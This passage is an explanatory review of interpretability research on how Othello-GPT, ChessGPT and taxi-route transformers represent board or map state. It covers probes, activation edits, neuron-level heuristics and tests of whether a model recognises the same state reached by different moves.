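The ranking measure misses some weaknesses, however. In the blog post's case studies, which edited a single layer, a newly legal move might rise from a log-probability of about −11 to −4, while ordinary legal moves were near −2. The edited model would rank such a move above the illegal ones but give it only about a seventh of the usual probability. Edits can also change how the model represents other squares. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, Baldwin flipped the disc on A1 in one position, and the model's representation of B2 flipped too. The model then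 gave a low probability to B4, which was a legal move on the intended board but not on the board the model now represented. The probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlap, either because the network stores them that way or because the probe picked up a correlation between the two squares.

Baldwin also replaced the whole residual stream after one layer with a vector that encoded the board from a different game. The model still separated legal from illegal moves fairly well. In about 28,000 tests, replacement worked best after layers 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6.

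### When the board is not the only route

From about move 30, roughly halfway through a game, the correct list of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, the reverse of what Nanda and colleagues expected. Few squares are empty by then and many of those are legal moves, so the model may be able to find them without the full board. In case requiring all 64 squares to be correct was too strict, the researchers also tried requiring only 90% of the squares, or only those that made the moves legal, and the pattern persisted.

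Edits to the board still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the average error from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model contains several circuits, or that it makes a rough prediction in early layers and uses the board to correct it in later layers. Hazineh and colleagues found that their edits were less effective later in the game. This may be because they changed one layer at a time, whereas Nanda and colleagues edited several.

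This is a useful precedent for the combined hypothesis about check, because a model can have an internal board that demonstrably influences its moves and still choose some moves by a simpler rule. Researchers have since found many narrow rules in Othello-GPT that respond to particular moves, and later tests suggest that its board is incomplete.

### Reading and editing ChessGPT's board

Othello favours a full board representation, because Othello-GPT's only task is to predict legal moves. According to the blog post, a chess model has more scope to use simpler methods instead, because chess pieces never change colour and the model can find a piece's starting square by looking up where that piece last moved. According to Karvonen, linear probes and edits had worked poorly on an Othello model trained on human games. He suspected that the model had seen too few games, and trained ChessGPT on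 about 120 times as many.

Karvonen's probes sort each square into 13 classes, one for empty and one for each of the six piece types on each side. He trained them on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000. They classified 99.1% of squares correctly in the 8-layer model, an average of about 0.6 errors per board, and 75.0% in an untrained copy. They also did well on the pieces that matter for check, with F1 scores of 0.998 for the mover's king and between 0.973 and 0.986 for the opponent's queen, rooks, bishops and knights. The scores on the untrained copy were between 0.48 and 0.69.

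To test whether ChessGPT uses this board, Karvonen recorded the move it chose in each of 5,000 positions, then deleted the piece it was about to move. He did this by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece and square, such as "my pawn on c2", from the model's activations, leaving the text unchanged. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* explains that deleting a random piece would be a weak test because most moves would stay legal. He then sampled five complete moves from the edited model and counted how many were legal without the piece.

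| 8-layer model | Legal on the original board | Legal on the edited board |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| Edit | 81.8% | 90.4% |

An edit that only suppressed moves by the deleted piece could also score well on the edited board, but the other column helps to rule this out. If both figures in the bottom row cover the same moves, at least 8.6% of the edited model's moves were legal only on the edited board. Those moves must go to or through the emptied square, so the model seems to treat it as free.

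The edit was imprecise and made the probe's reading of other pawns less distinct. A single edit near the middle of the network produced 85.5% legal moves on the edited board, while one at the last layer produced 42.5%, hardly more than no edit. Karvonen raised the rate to about 98% by choosing the best edit strength for each case, but this is an upper limit because he chose the strength by checking which one gave legal moves.

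In a January 2026 preprint, Davis and colleagues got a similar result with the linear-probe edits described in the previous section. However, their 88% is an average probability on tokens that fit a legal move, and one token is half a move in their notation. Karvonen's 90.4% is a share of complete moves, so the two figures measure different things.

Their preprint also includes an example of editing the opponent's pieces. After e2e4 d7d5, their model assigned 75.8% probability to capturing the pawn on d5. They then edited the activations to move Black's pawns from d5 and e7 to d7 and e5, which left White's e-pawn unable to capture or advance. The model now assigned 76% to moving the d-pawn and almost nothing to moving the e-pawn. This is only one example, but it suggests that researchers can add and remove the opponent's pieces as well as delete the mover's own.

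### What a probe cannot show

A probe can be accurate because it computes the answer itself. In the extreme case, a large enough probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and replay the game. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained the same kind of probe on a *control task*, in which each input has a random but fixed label. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, every distinct word might get a random part of speech. The network has no reason to represent such labels, so a probe that learns them must be memorising. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

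selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents this as a standard safeguard, but it can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that scored 74.48% on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That small gap made the method look unselective, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that nothing in the network's representations can help a probe learn random labels. A representation that identifies each word makes any fixed labelling of words easier to learn.

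The other common safeguard is to probe an untrained network, and these probes classified about 75% of squares correctly in both games. Neither control tasks nor untrained networks can show whether a trained model uses the information that a probe finds.

Hazineh and colleagues found that one-layer Othello models apparently don't use the board state that linear probes can read from their activations. They trained models with one to eight layers. Even the smallest, with one layer and one head, chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and probes read the board from it about as well as from the first layer of the 8-layer model, where they scored 90.8%. To test whether the models used this board, the researchers took two possible moves from the same position. They ran the model on the first move, changed the activations to encode the board after the second, and compared the resulting logits with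 those the model gives after the second move. The edit brought the logits closer in a model with four layers and one head, but not in the one-layer models.

So a model can play mostly legal moves and contain a readable board without getting its moves from that board. The one-layer result is less surprising than it sounds, because an edit after the only layer leaves no later layer to turn the changed board into different moves. The final step from the stream to the logits is nearly linear, so it could hardly compute legality, which depends on combinations of squares. The same reasoning may explain why edits at the last two layers of the 8-layer model had no effect, even though probe accuracy there was close to its peak. Similarly, Davis and colleagues' probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8 of 12, but their edits worked best between layers 3 and 7.

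*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* casts more doubt on the link between a model's internal board and its moves. The researchers searched for legal sequences of chess moves that would make a model predict an illegal one. Sequences chosen to confuse a board probe were not effective at this, and training the model together with a board probe hardly reduced its mistakes. When an attack did produce an illegal move, the probe's board agreed with the true position more closely than the model's prediction did. This doesn't contradict the successful edits, because a large change to the internal board can alter the moves even if other influences sometimes outweigh it in ordinary play.

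### Why the pieces do not settle the question of check

ChessGPT represents the mover's king and the opposing pieces accurately, and Karvonen's edits show that this board representation affects its moves. Neither result shows that the model uses the representation to determine whether the king is in check. To move a bishop, the network must represent where the bishop is and which squares are free. To detect a bishop's check, it must combine information about the bishop, the king and every square between them, and it must then rule out moves by unrelated pieces. A network could use its board representation to move the bishop but rely on the "+" in the move notation to detect check.

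Karvonen's edits were also nearly useless for testing how the model handles check, because he deleted a piece that the model was about to move. If that move is legal, the king is usually safe once the piece has left its square, so deleting the piece rarely exposes the king. The exceptions are moves that themselves protect the king, for instance by blocking a line or capturing an attacker. The edits also never removed an attacker.

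Kutasov and Steinberg did not report a probe trained to detect check on text without the sign. Such a probe would help here only if it were simple, because the residual stream contains almost the whole board, and a powerful probe could compute check from the pieces even if ChessGPT never does. A good comparison would be a probe of the same type that receives only the true position. If the probe on the activations does much better, the network has probably already combined the pieces into something closer to a representation of check.

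### Editing an attack

A more decisive experiment would create or remove an attack in ChessGPT's activations and leave the notation unchanged. No one appears to have published it. The two openings from the previous section would illustrate it well:

- In `;1.e4 e5 2.f4 Qh4+ 3.`, the experimenter deletes the checking queen from the model's board but leaves the "+" in the text.
- In `;1.e4 e5 2.d4 Qh4 3.`, the experimenter deletes the blocking pawn on f2, which puts the king in check on the edited board, though the text has no sign.

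In each case, the experimenter measures whether the model moves towards or away from replies that would answer a check, such as g3 instead of Nf3. The two edits together have four possible outcomes:

| | Deleting the pawn produces replies to check | Deleting the pawn does not |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the queen brings back ordinary moves | The position decides | The model needs both an attack and a sign |
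| Deleting the queen does not | Either an attack or a sign is enough | The sign decides, or the edits missed the computation |

The top right outcome would fit the SAE features that distinguish directions of attack but don't activate without the "+". It would also fit a model that detects the attack and then discounts it because the sign is missing. Adding a "+" after Qh4 in the second opening would help interpret this outcome. If deleting the pawn then has a strong effect, the model combines the sign with the attack.

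The bottom right outcome would be the hardest to interpret. If the reply depends on what the network computed at the final "4" of the queen's move, an edit at the full stop comes too late. The experimenter should edit every character from that "4" onwards, at several layers, using probes trained at those characters. The experimenter should also test the edit in other positions where the queen can be captured. Once the edit removes the queen from the board, the model should stop trying to capture it. If it doesn't, the edit has failed and the result is not evidence about check.

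A simpler version ends the text just after `Qh4`, before it shows whether the move gives check. If ChessGPT uses its board to predict the sign, deleting the pawn on f2 in the second opening should make "+" more likely, and adding a pawn there in the first should make it less likely. If the edits change the sign but not the replies, the model computes check when predicting the sign but relies on the notation when predicting the reply.

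The experiment would need many positions. It would also need control edits that change a similar piece without creating or removing a check, to measure the damage that editing does by itself. To detect weak effects, the experimenter could adapt a measure that Marosi and Antal use to compare two boards. It tests whether a model's preference between two moves shifts in the right direction, even if its first choice stays the same. A preference that doesn't depend on the board scores one half.

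The model that Davis and colleagues trained would be a good first test of the method, since its notation has no check sign to compete with the edit. The fine-tuned ChessGPT would then be the most informative comparison. If its replies to unmarked checks follow the edits and the original model's do not, fine-tuning has made the board representation influence the reply, which it did not before.

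## Othello-GPT's rules that fire on a particular move

A model can build its board representation partly from responses to single tokens. Edits to Othello-GPT's activations show that the model uses an internal board to choose moves, but they don't show how it works out what is on each square. In a 2024 project, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues traced part of that computation and found neurons that each activate on one particular move. Their best guess was that the model assembles the board from many local rules, many of which are usually but not always right.

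They label the rows of the board A to H from top to bottom and the columns 0 to 7, so the four starting discs are on D3, D4, E3 and E4. They also number the model's layers from 0 to 7. Later researchers kept both conventions, and the layer numbers below also start at 0. For instance, L1N421 is neuron 421 in the MLP of layer 1, the second layer.

### Neurons that detect a move

*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a note from the project, describes how the model works out which squares are occupied. Each of the 60 playable squares seems to have exactly one neuron in layer 0 that activates when the current token is that square. When someone plays B3, neuron L0N1442 activates and pushes the residual stream away from the probe's direction for "B3 is empty". The neuron responds to the token's own encoding and depends very little on the attention heads.

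Attention heads then carry the information to later moves. One head in layer 0 attends mostly to the previous move, another to the move before that, and others to all the earlier moves of one player. The note traces only the first two heads in detail. Nanda and colleagues found similar evidence in the weights. They computed what the heads in layer 0 write after attending to a given move and compared it with their probe's direction for "this square is empty". The average cosine similarity was −0.86, where −1 would mean opposite directions. Their probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention layer and 98.9% just after it.

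These neurons respond to a token in the same way whatever the rest of the position, and the response is always correct because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. Unlike the proposed "+" circuit, they update one square of the internal board, and other components combine that square with the rest before the model outputs a move.

### The A4 rule

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, another note from the project, examines disc ownership, starting with a game in which the sixth move was A4. After that move, the probe gave C4 roughly equal chances of being "mine" and "theirs" after layer 0, but classified it correctly as "theirs" after layer 1. Because the residual stream is a sum, each component's contribution along the probe's "C4 is mine" direction can be measured separately. The MLP of layer 1 contributed −0.77 and the attention heads +0.19. One neuron,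 L1N421, accounted for about 37% of the change.

The note concludes that this neuron follows a rule:

*If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".*

"Theirs" means the colour of the player who has just moved. A4 lies on the top edge, so a disc placed there can capture along the edge, down column 4 or along two diagonals. If the squares below it are full, a capture down the column is quite likely. The rule can leave out D4, which holds a disc from the start of the game.

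Suppose White has just played A4. The table shows squares B4 to F4 of column 4, from left to right, in four invented positions (○ white, ● black, · empty).

| Situation | Before A4 | After A4 | L1N421 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White captures down the column | ● ● ● ○ · | ○ ○ ○ ○ · | Active, right about all three squares |
| White captures elsewhere, B4 is already white | ○ ● ○ ○ · | ○ ● ○ ○ · | Active, wrong about C4 |
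| White captures elsewhere, no white disc closes the column | ● ● ● ● · | ● ● ● ● · | Active, wrong about all three squares |
| White captures elsewhere, B4 is empty | · ● ○ ○ · | · ● ○ ○ · | Inactive |

In a test set of 50 games, the neuron stayed inactive in the six where B4 or C4 was empty when A4 was played. It activated incorrectly in seven others, where C4 still belonged to the player to move, as did B4 in two of them. If A4 occurs in all 50 games, as the note implies, the neuron's activation was correct for both squares in 37 of the 44 games in which it activated, or 84%. This count does not cover D4.

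The model checks B4 with a second neuron, L0N377, which would activate on every A4 except that three attention heads in layer 0 suppress it when B4 appears earlier in the record. Otherwise, L0N377 activates and blocks L1N421, as it did in exactly the five games where A4 came before B4. In the sixth inactive case, C4 was empty. The author assumes that a similar mechanism checks that square but did not look for it.

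Later layers corrected all seven misfires. In one game, the probe classified C4 as "theirs" after layer 1, gave no clear result after layer 2 and correctly classified it as "mine" after layer 3. In the two slowest cases, the correct classification came after layer 4. The note doesn't identify the components that make the corrections.

The rule also accounts for only part of the original case. L1N421 contributed 37% of the change in the reading of C4, and about 60% of its activation came from the A4 token, either directly or through A4's own detector. The token therefore accounts for about 22% of the change through this neuron. Two other neurons in layer 1 also push the squares below A4 towards "theirs". These are measurements of direct contributions, and the note does not report how ablating L1N421 affects the board.

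*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises this work as a circuit for the flanking rule, which requires a move to trap discs. This summary could mislead, because the neuron detects only that A4 was the last move and that two squares are full, not which discs White has trapped. It therefore misfires when the capture runs in another direction.

### A bag of heuristics

Lin and colleagues conjectured that the model's board representation is the sum of many such rules, each usually but not always correct. They called this collection a bag of heuristics. They could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm. Much of their wider evidence concerns the next stage, where the model turns the board into a list of legal moves.

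A *board pattern* is a line of discs that makes a move legal, and the empty square where the line starts. Lin and colleagues treated every MLP neuron as a classifier whose output is positive when the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold, and looked for neurons that matched a set of patterns all making the same move legal. Across 60,000 boards, 610 neurons matched such a set with an F1 score above 0.99.

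Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns. Neurons of this kind in layers 4, 5 and 6 covered 75.2% of them, and including all neurons with F1 scores above 0.9 raised this to 90.6%. The true coverage is probably higher. Counting every line of at least three squares, from each of the 64 squares in every direction, gives exactly 1,036, but 76 of those lines start on one of the four central squares, where nobody can play. If they included these lines, the neurons covered about 81% and 98% of the 960 patterns that can occur.

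One neuron may respond to several patterns for the same square, so a pattern can be covered without having its own neuron. A match between a neuron and a pattern doesn't prove that the model uses the neuron, so Lin and colleagues ablated the pattern neurons and measured the probability of the corresponding move.

| Layers | Effect of ablating the pattern neurons |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Not many pattern neurons to test |
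| 3 to 6 | The move's probability fell by 1.5% on average; other squares changed by 0.03% |
| 7 | The move's probability rose by 15% on average |

The effect in the middle layers is specific to the correct square but small. The neurons in layer 7 have the opposite effect and suppress legal moves. Lin and colleagues suggest that this comes from training on random play, where the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. Without this suppression, a square that several patterns make legal might receive too much probability.

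Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. Lin and colleagues call them *clock neurons* and think they adjust the odds of moves to suit the phase of the game. A corner can't be played in the first few moves, for example, and becomes more likely later. The model also tends to give illegal squares next to a disc higher logits than other illegal squares, as if it applied a rule that a move must have an occupied neighbour, which is necessary for a legal move but not sufficient.

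They also followed the probe's reading of each square through the network and saw it rise and fall repeatedly between layers 0 and 4, as one would expect if fallible rules conflicted. This evidence is weakened by their use of a probe trained on layer 6 throughout, since some of the swings may come from earlier layers storing the board in a slightly different form.

### Describing neurons with decision trees

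Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for rules. For each neuron they trained a *decision tree*, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the position and predicts the neuron's activation from the answers. The questions could concern the content of any square, the last move, or which discs that move flipped. Each tree could ask at most four questions in a row and learned from 6,000 games. The researchers scored it by the share of the neuron's variation that it explained:

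R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²

Here a is the neuron's activation, â is the tree's prediction and ā is the average activation. In layer 5, the trees scored above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Linear regression and an older rule-learning algorithm did consistently worse, which suggests that many neurons respond to combinations of squares rather than to the sum of each square's separate effect.

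A tree converts easily into a readable rule. Each path that ends in a high activation is a list of conditions joined by "and", and the neuron's full description joins those lists by "or". For example, one list might be "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine". C0 is then a legal move because playing there would trap the disc on D1. A researcher can enter such a pattern to find the neurons whose descriptions it satisfies.

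To test whether these neurons cause the behaviour their rules describe, Singh and colleagues picked two patterns for each of the 60 playable squares, one diagonal and one along a row or column. Either pattern would make the square a legal move. They then set the activations of the neurons for one pattern to zero in two groups of positions, those with only that pattern and those with only the other. If the rules are right, the square's probability should fall much more in the first group. The table gives the share of cases in which it fell below a given fraction of its original value, for the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 area.

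| Probability fell below | Pattern matching the ablated neurons | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the original | 7.7% | 0.76% |
| 5% of the original | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| 10% of the original | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The ablation was ten times as likely to almost eliminate the move when the matching pattern was present as when it was absent. It was less selective near the centre, and Singh and colleagues suspect that squares there share more of their neurons. Over all 60 squares, the figures for the 1% threshold were 5.8% with the pattern and 1.5% without it.

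Even so, in about two thirds of cases, the square kept more than a tenth of its original probability after the neurons for its only matching pattern were removed. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that there must be other mechanisms they have not found. The trees' limited depth may explain part of the remaining probability. A line that traps n discs involves n + 2 squares, so a path of four questions can fully describe a capture of one or two discs but not of three. Other neurons may also respond to the same pattern in ways the trees describe poorly, and later components may compensate for the loss.

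Ablation lowered the model's legal-move accuracy in the matching positions only from 99.995% to 99.8%. This accuracy measures whether the legal moves still rank above the illegal ones, and a move can lose nearly all of its probability without falling below the illegal moves. In one example, ablation lowered the logit of D1 from 8.56 to 2.60, which cut its probability relative to an unchanged move almost 400-fold, but D1 still ranked above the illegal squares.

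In another experiment, the researchers took whole layers and replaced the neurons that the trees described well with the trees' predictions. The model still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas removing the neurons or fixing them at their average values sharply reduced accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6. However, the trees took the true board as input, so substituting them in the early layers gives the network information about the position that a program computed outside it. The result supports the account of how layers 5 and 6 turn a board into moves, but provides much less evidence about how the earlier layers compute the board.

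The many small rules seem to write their results in one shared place. Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe on the residual stream after layer 5, and it read the squares with 99.4% accuracy. They then erased the directions it used and trained a new probe, which reached only 33%. They conclude that the network holds no second linear copy of the board. The 33% figure is a little odd, because a probe that always predicted "empty" would do better on ordinary games unless the researchers had balanced the classes, but it still makes a second copy unlikely.

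### An attention mechanism that carries colours forward

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025), from a bachelor's thesis project, gives a different account of how the model tracks ownership. Hazineh and colleagues had found that some attention heads attend only to one player's moves, and Maar, building on this, found that most heads do. Their attention hardly varies from game to game and generally fades with distance, so what a head passes on depends mostly on what earlier positions contain.

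Maar proposes that these heads copy each disc's colour from the boards the model computed at earlier moves. A head that attends an odd number of moves back must swap "mine" and "yours", because the player to move has changed. The heads write most strongly from moves at which the disc flipped, so the result is roughly a weighted average of past readings in which the latest flip counts most. The MLP then only has to add the new disc and flip the ones it traps.

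This mechanism can repair mistakes. In his example, before layer 1's attention heads acted, the model's reading of D3 was "yours", the wrong colour. The disc had flipped three moves earlier, and layer 0 had recorded the flip at that move. The heads brought that information forward and changed the reading to "mine". It is an open question whether the same process corrects the A4 rule's misfires, but it acts in the right layers to do so.

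To measure how much of the attention heads' behaviour this explains, Maar reduced the stream to its average plus the "mine", "yours" and "flipped" directions, and passed that through the heads. The probe's readings of the resulting output and the real output agreed on 81.8% of occupied squares, and on up to 97% for certain combinations of square, layer and move. With only the "flipped" directions, agreement was 76.8%. Guessing between the two colours would give about 50%. Maar calls the mechanism a rough approximation of what the heads do.

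He, Ge and colleagues (2024) had already described something similar in one position in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*. After the eighth move of a game, particular attention heads combined an earlier representation of the board with the update from the latest move to represent the squares around D3 correctly. The researchers based this on specific inputs and don't claim to explain the model in general.

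Maar also tested whether neurons follow exact flipping rules, but could not confirm it. Each rule specifies a disc that closes a line, a direction, and the number of discs to flip between the closing disc and the new one. Neuron L1N1411, for example, appeared to handle lines that start on H7, G6 or F5 and run diagonally to C2. Maar assigned neurons to rules by how much more active they were when a rule applied. Then, for a given move, he fixed every neuron in the layer at its average activation except those assigned to the rules that applied, and checked whether the model still flipped the same discs. The model did no better than with every neuron fixed, except in later layers, where the procedure left many neurons unfixed.

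Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, and admits that his code may contain a bug, since he tested it thoroughly on only one example. The test is also demanding, because it requires a few neurons to flip the discs by themselves. L1N421 would probably fail such a test too, since it supplied only 37% of the change in the case that led to its discovery. The A4 rule is also different from the rules Maar tested, which state exactly when a line of discs must flip, while the A4 rule checks only whether squares are full. His result therefore counts against the idea that each neuron carries out one exact rule, but is compatible with many approximate rules that overlap.

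He also removed from the final MLP's input nearly everything that layers 1 to 6 had written at the current position, keeping only the residual stream after layer 0 and the output of the last attention layer. The model's top-ranked move was then illegal in 0.061% of cases, compared with 0.007% normally. The pattern neurons in the middle layers seem able to influence the move through the last attention layer, so measuring each neuron's direct effect on the logits may miss part of its influence.

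### Does a list of local checks count as an algorithm?

Calling the rules heuristics implies that the model lacks a general procedure for Othello. Critics of the label reply that the network would look like a collection of local checks even if it carried out such a procedure. For example, a circuit that adds two numbers in a few parallel steps uses gates that each perform a trivial operation on a few bits, and someone who examined the gates one at a time would not see that the circuit adds. Similarly, a program that checks legal moves with a few nested loops runs as a long series of small checks. If a machine performed all of those checks at once, their order would no longer reveal the loops.

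These critics propose another way to distinguish an algorithm from a collection of rules. In the theory of circuits, a family of circuits is *uniform* if a single program can generate the right circuit for every input size. By analogy, Othello-GPT's rules would count as an algorithm if a short description generated all of them, such as "for every square and every direction, check for a line of opposing discs that ends in one of your own".

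The other reply is that Othello-GPT cannot keep a board and update it after every move, as a person following a game does. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would take about 60 layers, one for each move. *information flow in transformers*, a post by the blogger nostalgebraist, explains why. At any layer, the computation for a token can use only what the preceding layers have produced at earlier tokens. If the board for move 19 is complete after layer 5, it becomes available to move 20 only in layer 6, when the board for move 20 should already be complete. Transformers have this restriction because it lets training process all the tokens of a text in parallel.

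The model therefore has to build each new board from unfinished versions of the old ones. To flip discs correctly every time, a module would need information about who owned each disc before the move, which depends on earlier flips that the same module has not finished computing. A sensible way to handle this is to apply rules that are probably right and then make corrections. Maar's mechanism fits the argument well, since each attention layer can use the partly corrected boards at earlier moves to improve the current one.

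Both replies weaken the case for a bag of heuristics. A model with many small rules could still be running an algorithm, and so could one with wrong intermediate results, because fast parallel circuits often compute possibilities that later steps discard. The limit on layers does rule out the step-by-step method, but it doesn't show that a network of this depth must approximate. Proofs for simpler tracking tasks show that shallow networks can get exact answers without going through the steps in order.

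A more important question is whether the corrections always succeed. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% at move 58. An exact method should not give illegal moves that much probability, but the errors could also come from imperfect training of the final layers. Lin and colleagues left it to future work to test whether the model fails on the rare positions that its rules handle badly.

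The evidence for uniformity is stronger at one of the two stages than at the other. The board patterns all follow from one short description, and if the corrected count is right, the neurons cover nearly all of them. At that stage, the network looks quite like a general rule learned separately for each square and direction. The model's tracking of ownership looks less systematic. Maar's flipping rules also follow from a short description, but most of them had no matching neurons or only a handful, while a few had a great many.

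Lin and colleagues report that the A4 rule does not carry over to shifted positions on the board, but this is partly due to geometry, which makes it weaker evidence against a general procedure than it may seem. Moving the rule one column to the right would replace D4, which is always occupied, with D5, which starts empty and would need its own check. Reflections and rotations would be a fairer test, because seven other edge squares (A3, H3, H4, D0, E0, D7 and E7) have the same relation to the centre as A4. If each has a neuron like L1N421, a single description generates all eight rules. Lin and colleagues do not report such a comparison. Even eight separate copies would not be wasteful, since the model has to check every square in the same pass whether or not the checks share a form.

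### How the A4 rule differs from a response to the check sign

Unlike the redundant "+" in chess, the A4 token is the only evidence that a player moved there. Deleting it gives a record of a different game, so even a model that tracks the board perfectly should behave differently. The deletion test that revealed ChessGPT's dependence on the "+" therefore has no equivalent in Othello.

The A4 rule also depends on more than the token. L1N421 first seemed to respond simply to A4, and only the six games in which it stayed inactive revealed the conditions on B4 and C4. Some of ChessGPT's check features, such as those for particular directions of attack, may combine a symbol with the position in the same way. A neuron or feature that depends on a token may therefore also depend on the board, and researchers can find this out only by varying the position while keeping the token fixed.

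The two kinds of response also differ in how much training penalizes their mistakes. If the A4 rule misfires in about one game in seven, as it does in the test set, then it misfired in millions of Othello-GPT's 20 million training games. Each misfire that reached the output raised the loss, which pushed the later layers to learn the corrections. ChessGPT's training created no such pressure, because the check signs in its games were practically never wrong or missing.

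## Testing whether a model recognises one position reached by different moves

Probes, ablations and edits all require access to a model's activations. A researcher who can see only the model's predictions can still test whether it tracks the state by comparing its predictions after different sequences of moves. If two sequences reach the same state, a model that tracks the state must allow the same continuations after both. If they reach different states, some continuation is legal after only one of them, and the model must allow that continuation only after that sequence.

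Chess players speak of a *transposition* when different move orders lead to the same position:

`;1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.`

`;1.c4 Nf6 2.d4 e6 3.`

White advances the same two pawns in both games, but in opposite orders. If a model often plays 3.Nc3 after the first record but gives it almost no probability after the second, it is responding to something other than the position. If Black plays 2...e5 instead, the capture dxe5 distinguishes the new position from the original, because it is legal only when a black pawn stands on e5.

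A chess state includes the positions of the pieces and the rights to castle and to capture en passant. Those rights depend on earlier moves, so a fair test has to compare move sequences that lead to the same rights as well as the same piece positions.

### Compression and distinction

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from formal language theory, implies that for any two distinct states, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other. That sequence may be long, so a test of only the next move can miss the difference. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. With 1,000 rows, a model that gives every column a probability of 1/7, regardless of the position, makes a valid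 move in more than 99% of states.

They propose measures that also look at longer continuations. Language models give every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if each of its tokens gets more than a threshold, normally 1%. For two sequences s₁ and s₂, the model's *boundary* is the set of shortest continuations that it accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. The true boundary contains the shortest continuations that are legal after s₁ but not after s₂. Three scores follow from this:

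- *Compression precision* uses pairs that reach the same state. The true boundary is empty, so a pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and 0 if it is not.
- *Distinction recall* uses pairs that reach different states. It is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂.
- *Distinction precision* uses the same kind of pair. It is the share of the model's boundary that really is legal after s₁ and illegal after s₂.

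The Connect-4 model that ignores the board treats all sequences alike, so it has perfect compression but zero distinction recall. A model that treated every sequence as unique would fail at compression instead.

Compression is a severe test because a single rejected token fails the pair. Vafa and colleagues draw 30 complete continuations from the model after s₁ and check whether the model accepts every token of each one after s₂. If a model wrongly rejects one token in 1,000, each continuation has 50 tokens, and the errors are independent, the model fails 78% of pairs. A low score therefore shows that the model is not fully consistent, but not that it usually fails to recognise the shared state.

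### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the measures to transformers trained on taxi routes. Each route consists of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions through a street map with 4,580 intersections. The state is the current intersection and the destination. They trained one model on shortest routes, one on shortest routes through maps with randomly altered street lengths, and one on random walks.

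| Training routes | Top prediction is a legal step | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The figures in the second column are rounded, and no model was perfect. The first model also found the true shortest route for 97% of new start and destination pairs. All three models scored very well on the two older tests, but even the best model treated two routes to the same state differently in half of cases. That model scored 100% on compression when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next step, so its inconsistencies appear only further along the route.

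The low distinction recall of the first two models is harder to interpret. A model trained on shortest routes may give a legal but roundabout turn a probability below 1%, which the measure counts as rejecting the turn. Such a model could represent the street map accurately and still score badly. This matters less for compression, because both routes in a pair reach the same position and have the same destination, so the same turns are shortest after both.

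Forced detours avoid the problem. While the model was generating a route, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced its chosen step with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. They then checked whether the finished route was valid. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, the success rate of the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. Its training routes average about 40 tokens, and at a 1% chance roughly two thirds of routes that long would contain no detour, so a single detour was apparently enough to make the model fail in most cases. The random-walk model still completed 97% of routes with a 50% chance of a detour at each step.

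Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, which contained flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. The model's errors therefore do not appear to be occasional random deviations from a correct map.

A later study, *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), disputes where the failure occurs. The researchers tested a taxi model on pairs of routes to the same intersection. As they moved the destination farther away, compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, yet in 99.8% of conditions they could still decode the correct shared intersection from the model's activations after both routes. The model seems to have recognised that the routes met, then lost track of its position on the long route that followed. Compression over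 long continuations therefore doesn't distinguish between failing to recognise a state and losing track of it later.

Changing a transformer's depth or training can also raise these low scores. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains on the taxi task from using 48 layers instead of 12, while wider layers hardly helped. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) improved compression by training a model to predict several tokens ahead.

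### Two Othello models

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on two models from Li and colleagues: the Othello-GPT of the earlier sections, trained on random legal games, and a model trained on championship games. The last three columns give the share of games that contained only legal moves when each move had the stated chance of being a forced random detour.

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% | 10% |
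|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0% | 65% | 27% | 100% | 66% | 5% |
| Random | 98% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 97% |

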